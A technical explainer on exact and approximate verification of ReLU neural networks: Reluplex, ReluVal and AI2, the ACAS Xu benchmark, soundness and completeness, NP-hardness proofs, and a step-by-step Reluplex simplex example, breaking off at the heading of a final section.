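# Reluplex, ReluVal and AI2: exact and approximate verification of ReLU neural networks

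## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically how the trained network behaves on every input in a region, including untested ones. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries either to prove that every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition or to find an input whose output violates it. Much of the early work dealt with networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), functions that replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged.

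Three tools from 2017 and 2018 do this in different ways. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, Stanford, 2017) extends a standard solver for linear constraints so that it can search a ReLU network exactly. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2018) encloses all the allowed inputs in a geometric shape and pushes that shape through the network layer by layer. AI2 stands for Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence, and the tool has no connection with the Allen Institute for AI, which uses the same abbreviation. ReluVal, introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, Columbia University, 2018), computes lower and upper bounds on the outputs and cuts the input region into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose.

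### Layers, weights and the ReLU

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a list of numbers. The first layer holds the input. Every number after that comes from a neuron, which multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and adds a constant, its bias. Neurons in the hidden layers (those between input and output) then apply the ReLU to this weighted sum:

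ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each layer computes v_new = ReLU(W · v_old + b), where W is the matrix of weights, b is the vector of biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay constant during verification.

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it returns zero. At an input of zero, both states give the same output. Weighted sums are linear, so all the difficulty in verification comes from the ReLUs. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant.

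Over a region of inputs, the same ReLU may be active for some inputs and inactive for others. A verifier rarely has the exact range of a neuron's weighted sum, so it works from bounds on it. If the bounds are 0.3 and 2, the ReLU is active throughout the region and the verifier can drop the max from the formula. If they are −1 and 2, the ReLU is unstable, meaning that the bounds allow either state. Better bounds can show that an unstable ReLU is always active or always inactive over the region, without any change to the network. Much of the work in verification is finding such bounds without too much computation.

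A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show all of this:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = h₁ + h₂, with x anywhere in [−1, 1]

The weights into the hidden layer are 1 and −1, the weights out of it are both 1, and the biases are zero, so the network computes the absolute value, y = |x|. At x = 0.5 the first neuron gives 0.5 and the second gives 0, so y = 0.5. At x = −0.8 they give 0 and 0.8, so y = 0.8. Both ReLUs are unstable on [−1, 1], but neither is on [0.2, 1], where x is always positive and −x is always negative. Katz and colleagues use the same equations in their running example, though they query the network only on inputs from 0 to 1, where the output equals the input.

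### Properties and counterexamples

A property consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for every one of them. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) writes a property as the implication that if x is in the set X, then f(x) is in the set Y, where f is the network. For the small network, let X be the interval [−1, 1] and Y be all numbers up to 1.2, so the property is that the output never exceeds 1.2 for inputs in that interval.

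This property holds with some margin, because |x| is at most 1 on that interval. A person who recognises that the network computes the absolute value can see this immediately, but a verifier is given only the weights.

The property covers infinitely many inputs, but a single counterexample, an x in [−1, 1] for which y is greater than 1.2, would disprove it. Verifiers therefore generally negate the property and search for a counterexample. Here, the verifier looks for values that together satisfy −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂ and y > 1.2. In terms taken from logic, the result is SAT ("satisfiable") if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none exists, in which case the property holds. Newcomers often confuse the two because UNSAT sounds like a failure, although it is the result a designer hopes for.

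Unlike an UNSAT result without a proof, a counterexample is also easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the input and look at the output. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers of this yearly competition rely on such checks because they generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it.

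### The ACAS Xu networks

The first standard test set for verifiers came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes sensor data about a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises whether to turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks totaling under 3 MB.

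Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network is used. The previous advisory has five possible values and the time has nine, from 0 to 100 seconds, so there are 45 networks. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and outputs five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The lowest score marks the best action, whereas image classifiers normally pick the highest.

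One property that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks covers a distant, slow intruder. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, then the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. Another property requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, with both conditions defined by numerical ranges. Such properties constrain a single piece of advice. They don't establish that an aircraft following the advice from one moment to the next will avoid the intruder. That also depends on the aircraft's motion, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work.

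The ACAS Xu networks are tiny by current standards, at about 13,000 parameters each, but they are still in use. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu instances, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit (Ladner et al.).

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Before the networks were introduced, certification work on the collision avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues regard this as insufficient for the networks, which are continuous functions and can behave incorrectly between tested points, however many of those points are correct. A grid of 1.5 million points over five inputs has only about 17 values for each input.

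Random testing can miss a violation even in the small network. If the limit is 0.999 instead of 1.2, the property fails only for inputs within 0.001 of either end of the interval, which together make up a thousandth of its length. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random has a chance of 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, of finding no violation. More samples reduce that chance but never to zero, and in a network with hundreds of inputs, the violating inputs can be a far smaller fraction of the input space.

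A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but there can be far too many to test one by one. Gehr and colleagues considered an image of a handwritten 8 in which 84 bright pixels could each become brighter independently. They calculated that, with pixel values stored as 64-bit numbers, there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ such images.

Samples can support a proof only if something else limits how much the output can change between them. Katz and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that replaced the continuous neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points. Its conclusion that no counterexample exists depends on the assumption that those points represent everything around them.

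### Local robustness

The brightened 8 is an instance of the property that verifiers check most often in image classifiers. Small changes to a correctly classified input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make a network give the wrong label. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Local robustness rules them out around one chosen input: no input within a stated distance of it changes the predicted label. In the version that Katz and colleagues use, a network is δ-locally-robust at x if

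‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ implies that x′ and x get the same label.

‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the condition lets every pixel or sensor reading move by up to δ at the same time. The allowed inputs form a box around x. For an ACAS Xu network, "the same label" means that the same advisory has the lowest score.

A proof of local robustness covers only the inputs near one chosen input. It doesn't show that the label is right, since a network can give the same wrong label to all of those inputs. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs. Checking it doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer limits the search to a small input region, and they managed to prove it only for small networks.

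### Sound and complete

A verifier can fail by passing a network that breaks the property, or by not reaching an answer. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either "holds" or a real counterexample. Given enough time, a verifier that is both sound and complete therefore always produces a proof or a real counterexample.

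| The verifier returns | The property in fact holds | The property is in fact violated |
|---|---|---|
| "holds" | Correct | Wrong: a counterexample exists. Soundness excludes this case. |
| "violated" | Wrong: a false alarm. Completeness excludes this case. | Correct |
| "unknown" | No conclusion. Completeness excludes this answer. | No conclusion. Completeness excludes this answer. |
| "timeout" | No conclusion within the time limit | No conclusion within the time limit |

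The last two rows look alike to a user, and the competition awards zero points for either, but "unknown" means that the method has finished without an answer and more time would not help. A complete method can still time out, because completeness sets no limit on how long the answer may take. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) include a typical claim from the team behind the verifier PyRAT, that on ReLU networks it "will always give a true or false result given enough time".

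The definition of completeness varies slightly between authors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the verifier must never return "unknown" and every "violated" must be correct. They list termination, the guarantee that the run ends, as a separate requirement.

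Methods that use an over-approximation, a set that contains every value the network can produce and possibly others, are usually sound but not complete. Suppose that a method has established that the output of the small network lies somewhere in [0, 1.1]. Every number in that interval is below 1.2, so the property holds, even though the network never reaches 1.1. A cruder method might give [0, 1.5]. This interval is also correct, but it doesn't settle whether the property holds, because the network may never produce the values between 1.2 and 1.5. A careful tool then returns "unknown", since "violated" would be a false alarm. Gehr and colleagues acknowledge that AI2, though its proofs can be trusted, may fail to prove a property that is true.

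SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, works this way. It searches quickly for counterexamples, then computes bounds on the outputs. Ladner and colleagues report that it returns UNSAT when the bounds suffice and "unknown" otherwise.

A verifier can easily be complete without being sound. Szász and colleagues point out that any heuristic search for counterexamples is complete if it returns "true" when it finds nothing. If the property holds, there is no counterexample to find, so "true" is correct. If the search finds a counterexample, it is a real one. But the search wrongly returns "true" when it misses an existing counterexample, as the random tester did with the limit of 0.999.

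SobolBox, another 2026 entry, comes close to this pattern. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs by numerical optimisation, and may return UNSAT if the output range it has found stays within the condition. That range is an under-approximation, because it contains only values the network produces and may omit some of them. The tool's own description calls its UNSAT results "high-confidence but unsound". It is not strictly complete either, since it returns "unknown" in some cases.

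For a safety case, soundness matters more than completeness, because a false "holds" can put a faulty network into service, while an "unknown" leaves the question open. Reluplex and ReluVal are designed to be both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. AI2 gives up completeness for speed, which makes sense because exact verification is NP-complete.

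## Why is exact verification hard?

### Up to 2ⁿ linear programs

Suppose a ReLU has weighted sum z and output h. A verifier can fix the ReLU as active by adding the constraints z ≥ 0 and h = z, or as inactive by adding z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and deciding whether they have a solution is a linear program. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

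The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which states a counterexample would produce, so a verifier may have to try every combination. The small network for |x| has two unstable ReLUs on [−1, 1], which gives four linear programs:

| h₁ = ReLU(x) | h₂ = ReLU(−x) | Inputs that fit | Largest output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| active | active | only 0 | 0 |
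| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 |

No combination allows an output above 1.2, so the property from the previous section holds. If the limit were 0.999, the first program would find the counterexample x = 1.

With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, checking every combination would mean solving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs. Katz and colleagues observed this growth in practice when they encoded each ReLU as a choice between two cases for general-purpose solvers, and concluded that the approach works only for very small networks.

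Many combinations fit no input, or only a single point, as in the last two rows of the table. A better count is the number of regions on which the network is linear. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the order of n^(Ld) for a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, which is still too many regions to check one by one.

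### From a logical formula to a network

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. If so, no method, even one that skips most of these linear programs, is fast on every network unless P = NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if every problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

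A "yes" answer here means SAT, so a counterexample exists. Deciding whether the property holds is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete because the original is NP-complete. This is one reason it is easier to document a violation than to prove that a property holds, because some true properties have no short proof of any kind unless NP = coNP.

Katz and colleagues showed that the search is at least as hard as every problem in NP by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into verification. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins three literals with "or", and each literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

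The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It consists of small components, or gadgets:

- The negation gadget turns x into 1 − x.
- The clause gadget takes three literals and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).
- The final neuron adds up the outputs of all the clause gadgets.

The clause gadget outputs 1 − 1 = 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 − 0 = 1 if one is 1. Because of the ReLU, two or three true literals also give 1, so they can't make up for a false clause elsewhere. The sum over all m clauses therefore reaches m only if every clause is true.

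Take the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c):

| a, b, c | First clause | Second clause | Third clause | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row satisfies the formula. In the second row, all three literals in the second clause are 0, so its gadget gives 0. Suppose the property is that the sum never reaches 3. A counterexample to this property is a satisfying assignment, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

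### The gap in the printed proof

This argument assumes that every input is exactly 0 or 1. The input region of a verification problem is normally a box, which also contains the values in between, and the translation can fail there. One example is the formula made of all eight clauses on three variables a, b and c, one for each pattern of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the sum is 7 whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. But at a = b = c = 0.5, every literal is 0.5, so the literals in each clause add up to 1.5 and all eight clause gadgets give 1. The sum is then 8, so the verifier would report a satisfying assignment that doesn't exist.

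Katz and colleagues knew that they had to exclude such inputs. For each input x they added a gadget that computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and they required its output to lie in [0, ε]. They called it straightforward that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass this test. In fact x = 0.5 passes, because both terms are 0 there and 0 is in the permitted range. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out the error and noted that for ε up to 1/2, every x in [0, 1] passes. The printed construction therefore accepts every formula, satisfiable or not, since setting all the inputs to 0.5 always works.

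The NP-hardness claim is correct even though the first published argument for it was wrong, and a small change repairs the gadget. If the output must equal ε, for ε at most 1/2, only x = 0 and x = 1 pass. With ε = 0.2, for example, x = 0.1 gives 0.1 and x = 0.5 gives 0, so both fail. Sälzer and Lange's version sets ε = 1/2, which turns the gadget into |x − 1/2|, and requires the value 1/2. They note that Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget slightly differently in a later version of their paper.

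### Guessing states instead of inputs

The proof that the problem is in NP, the other half of NP-completeness, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, which is checked by running the network on it and testing whether the conditions hold. This check takes polynomial time only if the counterexample can be written in reasonably few digits. Inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and the proof did not show that a short counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does.

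Sälzer and Lange used a different certificate, with one bit for each ReLU to record whether it is active or inactive. A computer checks the certificate by solving the linear program for those states. For the small network with the limit 0.999, the certificate would be "first active, second inactive", and solving the linear program would give the input.

This also closes the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses this fact to show that if a counterexample exists, a short one does too. The certificate of Katz and colleagues therefore works, but the proof relies on the ReLU states.

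The new proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because their states are the only thing to guess. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification therefore takes polynomial time, however many inputs and linear neurons the network has. With no ReLUs, the problem is a single linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also notes.

### How simple a hard network can be

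One might hope that the hard cases need elaborate networks. Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that one hidden layer and one output are enough. For a formula with k variables, their network computes

y = Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − sum of the clause's literals)

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, as in the small network. On the box [0, 1]ᵏ the first sum is at most k/2, and it reaches k/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Each false clause then costs 1. So y can equal k/2 only if the formula is satisfiable. In the three-clause example the target is 1.5. The satisfying input (1, 0, 0) reaches it, (1, 0, 1) gives 0.5, and the troublesome midpoint now gives 0.

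The problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias comes from {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational c and d. Their 2022 version adds that it stays hard in pure ReLU networks where each neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weights.

Exact verification remains hard even when the input region is fixed in advance and only the network varies. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that, for any fixed region that contains a small ball and any threshold t, it is coNP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and one output stays at or below t on that region. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph with positive and negative edge weights can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network adds up w·|xᵢ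 − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the edge's weight and xᵢ and xⱼ are the values of its two vertices. If the vertices in one group have the value 1 and the rest have the value 0, the sum is the total weight of the edges between the groups.

Many control networks have few inputs (five in the case of ACAS Xu), which makes verification somewhat easier. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of linear regions is polynomial in the width of the layers, so a verifier can enumerate them in polynomial time. But Froese and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables), the exponent has to grow with the number of inputs, and plain enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case. They also proved that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard. Therefore,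 unless P = NP, a fast method such as AI2 can't guarantee that its bounds are close to the true values on every network, even though it can guarantee that they are correct.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proved that verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single input in [0, 1] and only four neurons per hidden layer, if the number of layers can grow. The proof encodes a truth assignment as one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, (true, false, false) becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. Successive layers read off the digits and evaluate the clauses. The hard part is again to exclude numbers that encode no assignment, which the proof does with a subnetwork whose output is zero only very close to the 2ᵏ valid codes for k variables. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved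 in polynomial time because the network computes a monotonic function with few linear pieces. Whether the problem is NP-complete with two or three neurons per layer is still open.

All of this assumes that the weights are known exactly. If they may vary within a tolerance, verifying even the simplest networks becomes hard, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). The problem is then ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ contains NP and may be larger.

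### What this means for trained networks

The networks in these proofs are constructed to encode logical formulas and graphs, rather than trained for a task. If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness implies that every exact verifier is slow on some networks, but it doesn't determine how long a particular trained network will take to verify. Katz and colleagues compared exact verification to solving logical formulas, where solvers often do well in practice even though the problem is hard in the worst case. In many of its tests, their tool, Reluplex, had to split on only a small fraction of the ReLUs.

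A possible explanation for this gap is that instances are hard only when the weights take exactly the right values, as 1/2 and 1 do in the constructions above, and training would hardly ever produce such coincidences. A similar argument does explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its bad worst case. A little random noise in the data makes its expected running time polynomial.

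Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that exact verification can remain hard after random noise is added to a network's parameters. Soltanalian considers an arbitrary network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to each of them. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way, randomised algorithms could solve all NP problems in polynomial time, which few researchers believe. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

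The proof relies on a wide gap between the two answers. It is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest possible number of false clauses. The maximum is therefore m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), so the answer for the noisy network is almost always the same as for the original.

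Soltanalian states that the theorem doesn't predict running times on trained networks. It still allows fast algorithms when training produces wide margins, the architecture is special, or few neurons are unstable. Verifiers can most directly influence the number of unstable neurons, by computing better bounds. If the bounds prove that 280 of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network are stable, at most 2²⁰ linear programs remain, about a million, and each further ReLU proved stable halves that maximum.

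## How does Reluplex decide a property?

Reluplex avoids solving most of the 2ⁿ linear programs by postponing the decision about whether each ReLU is active or inactive. It first searches for values that satisfy the linear constraints alone, then repairs the ReLUs that those values violate. It fixes a ReLU's state only when the repairs keep failing. The name is short for "ReLU with simplex", after the simplex method for solving linear constraints. Later tools, including Marabou and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), build on this procedure.

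### Satisfiability modulo theories

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex as a component of an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution when its basic statements belong to a theory such as linear arithmetic. Most SMT solvers divide the work between two programs. A SAT engine handles "and", "or" and "not", and treats each inequality as a plain true-or-false variable. A theory solver then checks whether the inequalities that the engine has set to true can all hold at once.

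The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example "x ≥ 10 and (x < 0 or y ≥ 0)". The SAT engine might first set x ≥ 10 and x < 0 to true, which satisfies the formula's logical structure. The theory solver rejects this, and the engine records that the two can't both be true. The engine then tries x ≥ 10 and y ≥ 0, for which the theory solver finds the solution x = 10 and y = 0.

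We can encode a ReLU for such a solver as an "or" between its active and inactive cases. The SAT engine then has to choose a case for every ReLU, which again means 2ⁿ linear programs in the worst case. Katz and colleagues instead built the ReLU into the theory solver. The network and the negated property then form one list of constraints joined by "and", and the SAT engine is used only when the theory solver needs to split a ReLU into its two cases.

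### The simplex method

The theory solver for linear arithmetic is usually a version of the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947. Simplex first finds any solution or shows that none exists, then finds a solution that maximises some quantity. Verification needs only the first phase.

Simplex turns each inequality into an equation with a new variable and a bound on that variable. One of the textbook's examples has three:

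- s₁ = x + y, with s₁ ≥ 0
- s₂ = −2x + y, with s₂ ≥ 2
- s₃ = −10x + y, with s₃ ≥ −5

The equations together form the tableau. The variables on the left are basic and those on the right are non-basic. The solver can set a non-basic variable directly, while the values of the basic variables follow from the equations. It starts with every variable at 0, so the equations hold but some bounds may not. From then on it keeps the equations true and repairs the bounds with two operations:

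- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones.
- A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one. The solver solves an equation for the non-basic variable and substitutes the result into the other equations.

Here s₂ starts at 0 but must be at least 2. It is basic, so the solver pivots it with x, which gives x = 0.5y − 0.5s₂. It then updates s₂ to 2, and x becomes −1. This makes s₁ equal to −1, which breaks its bound. The solver pivots s₁ with y and updates s₁ to 0, which gives x = −2/3 and y = 2/3. All three bounds now hold, so the answer is SAT.

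A pivot is useful only if the non-basic variable has slack, meaning it can move in the required direction without leaving its own bounds. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its equation has slack, the problem has no solution. Suppose the solver reaches the equation s₃ = −3s₁ − 2s₂, with s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 2 and s₃ ≥ 1. The right-hand side is at most −4, so s₃ cannot reach 1 and the problem is UNSAT.

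Poorly chosen pivots could make the solver cycle through the same sets of basic variables forever. Bland's rule prevents this by always choosing the first suitable variable in a fixed order.

### Pairs that may disagree

Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables. The variable z holds the weighted sum from the previous layer, and h holds the value that goes to the next layer. Katz and colleagues call them the backward-facing and forward-facing variables. Simplex already lets variables violate their bounds for a while, and Reluplex also lets a pair violate h = max(0, z) for a while. Its additional rules deal with such pairs:

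| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | The pair disagrees, z is non-basic and h ≥ 0 | Sets z to the value of h |
| Update_f | The pair disagrees and h is non-basic | Sets h to max(0, z) |
| PivotForRelu | z or h is basic | Swaps it with a non-basic variable, so that an update becomes possible |
| ReluSplit | The bounds on z allow both signs | Creates one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0 |
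| ReluSuccess | Every variable is within its bounds and every pair agrees | Returns SAT |

Two of these rules need additions to the versions in the 2017 paper. ReluSplit there changes only the bounds on z, but z ≥ 0 does not by itself force h to equal z. The version in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* adds h = z to the active subproblem and h = 0 to the inactive one. In that version, PivotForRelu also cannot swap a variable with its own partner, because changing one of the two can then change the other, and the repair may fail.

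The rules don't specify the order in which to apply them. In their implementation, Katz and colleagues fixed all bound violations before repairing any pair. Repairing a pair could push other variables out of bounds, and whenever it did, the solver fixed the bounds again. The solver counted the updates and pivots spent on each pair and split on that pair only when the count reached five, a number that had worked well in experiments. The idea is that a few repairs will fix most pairs, so only the rest need a split.

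### A query solved without splitting

The running example in the 2017 paper asks whether the small network can produce an output between 0.5 and 1 from an input between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues describe the network's output as always identical to its input. Their equations in fact compute |x|, which makes no difference on this interval. In the notation used so far, the tableau is:

- a₁ = −x + z₁
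- a₂ = x + z₂
- a₃ = −h₁ − h₂ + y

The new variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ have 0 as both lower and upper bound. When all three are 0, the equations say that z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂, as in the network. The other bounds are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1, h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. The run goes as follows:

| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
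| Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with h₁, update a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₁ and h₁ disagree |
| Update_b on z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, update a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₂ with z₂, update a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The last row satisfies every bound, and both pairs agree, since max(0, 0.5) = 0.5 and max(0, −0.5) = 0. ReluSuccess returns SAT with x = 0.5, without the solver having split into cases on whether a ReLU was active.

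This run depends on a lucky choice in its third row. If the solver had pivoted a₃ with h₂ instead, h₂ would be 0.5 and z₂ would be 0. Update_b would then raise z₂ to 0.5, making a₂ = x + z₂ too large. Since x is at its lower bound of 0, only z₂ can decrease, and it returns to 0. Repeating this repair would never finish, but the limit of five repairs ends the loop by forcing a split. In both subproblems h₂ must be 0, so h₁ must supply the 0.5.

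### Tighter bounds

The solver can often avoid such a loop by deriving tighter bounds as it runs. Each equation in the tableau gives bounds on its basic variable. To get an upper bound, the solver multiplies each positive coefficient by its variable's upper bound and each negative coefficient by its variable's lower bound, then adds the products. To get a lower bound, it uses the opposite bound for each variable. In the example above, x ≥ 0 and z₂ = −x give z₂ ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive and h₂ = 0 from the start.

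If the derived lower bound on z or h is above 0, the ReLU is active in every solution, and if the upper bound on z is below 0, it is inactive. Either way, the solver can then treat it as linear. Ordinary simplex solvers derive bounds sparingly because the calculation takes time. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile because each ReLU eliminated this way could otherwise double the remaining work. Their implementation tightened the bounds on one variable after every pivot and went through the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots.

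The property from the first section, that the small network's output never exceeds 1.2 on [−1, 1], shows how bounds and splits work together. The solver looks for an input with y ≥ 1.2 rather than y > 1.2, because the basic form of simplex doesn't handle strict inequalities. If no such input exists, the property holds.

The input bounds put z₁ and z₂ in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1] and y is at most 2. This is compatible with y ≥ 1.2, so the forward bounds don't decide the query. Repairs can't decide it either. A search like the one above would set y, h₁ and z₁ to 1.2, which requires x = 1.2. Moving x back to its upper bound of 1 lowers z₁ to 1, so h₁ no longer equals ReLU(z₁).

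After five repairs, the solver splits on the pair z₁ and h₁:

- If z₁ ≥ 0, then x is in [0, 1] and h₁ = x. The other weighted sum, z₂ = −x, is at most 0, so h₂ = 0. Therefore y = x, which is at most 1.
- If z₁ ≤ 0, then x is in [−1, 0] and h₁ = 0. Now z₂ = −x is at least 0, so h₂ = −x. Therefore y = −x, which is again at most 1.

In both subproblems, y has an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 1.2. These bounds contradict each other, so neither subproblem has a solution and Reluplex returns UNSAT. The search needed two subproblems instead of the four linear programs in the previous section's table, because fixing one ReLU also determined the other.

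The solver can also derive bounds backwards from the output, and on this query those bounds make even the one split unnecessary. Rewriting the last equation as h₁ = y − h₂ gives h₁ ≥ 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so h₁'s ReLU must be active. By symmetry, h₂ ≥ 0.2 and its ReLU must also be active. Then z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0.2, which is impossible because z₂ = −z₁. The same argument works for any limit above 1. Whether a run needs the split therefore depends on which equations are in the solver's tableau when it derives bounds.

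### Undoing several splits at once

When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current set of splits can't lead to a solution. The simplest response is to undo the latest split and try its other case, but the solver can undo several splits at once if the latest ones didn't contribute to the contradiction. Katz and colleagues give the example of a search that is eight splits deep when it finds a contradiction that split 5 had already caused. The contradiction would appear whatever the choices in splits 6, 7 and 8, so the solver can undo all three and go straight to the other case of split 5. Those three splits have eight combinations of cases, so this can save the solver from examining up to seven of them.

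SAT and SMT solvers used this technique, called conflict analysis, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The solver must track which splits each derived bound depends on. This extra bookkeeping is worthwhile when a network has hundreds of ReLUs and most of them have little effect on the contradiction.

Another shortcut can help only with finding counterexamples. If the lower bound on z is only slightly negative, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds is real, but if it finds none, it can't conclude UNSAT, because there might be a solution where z is negative.

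### Why the answers are right

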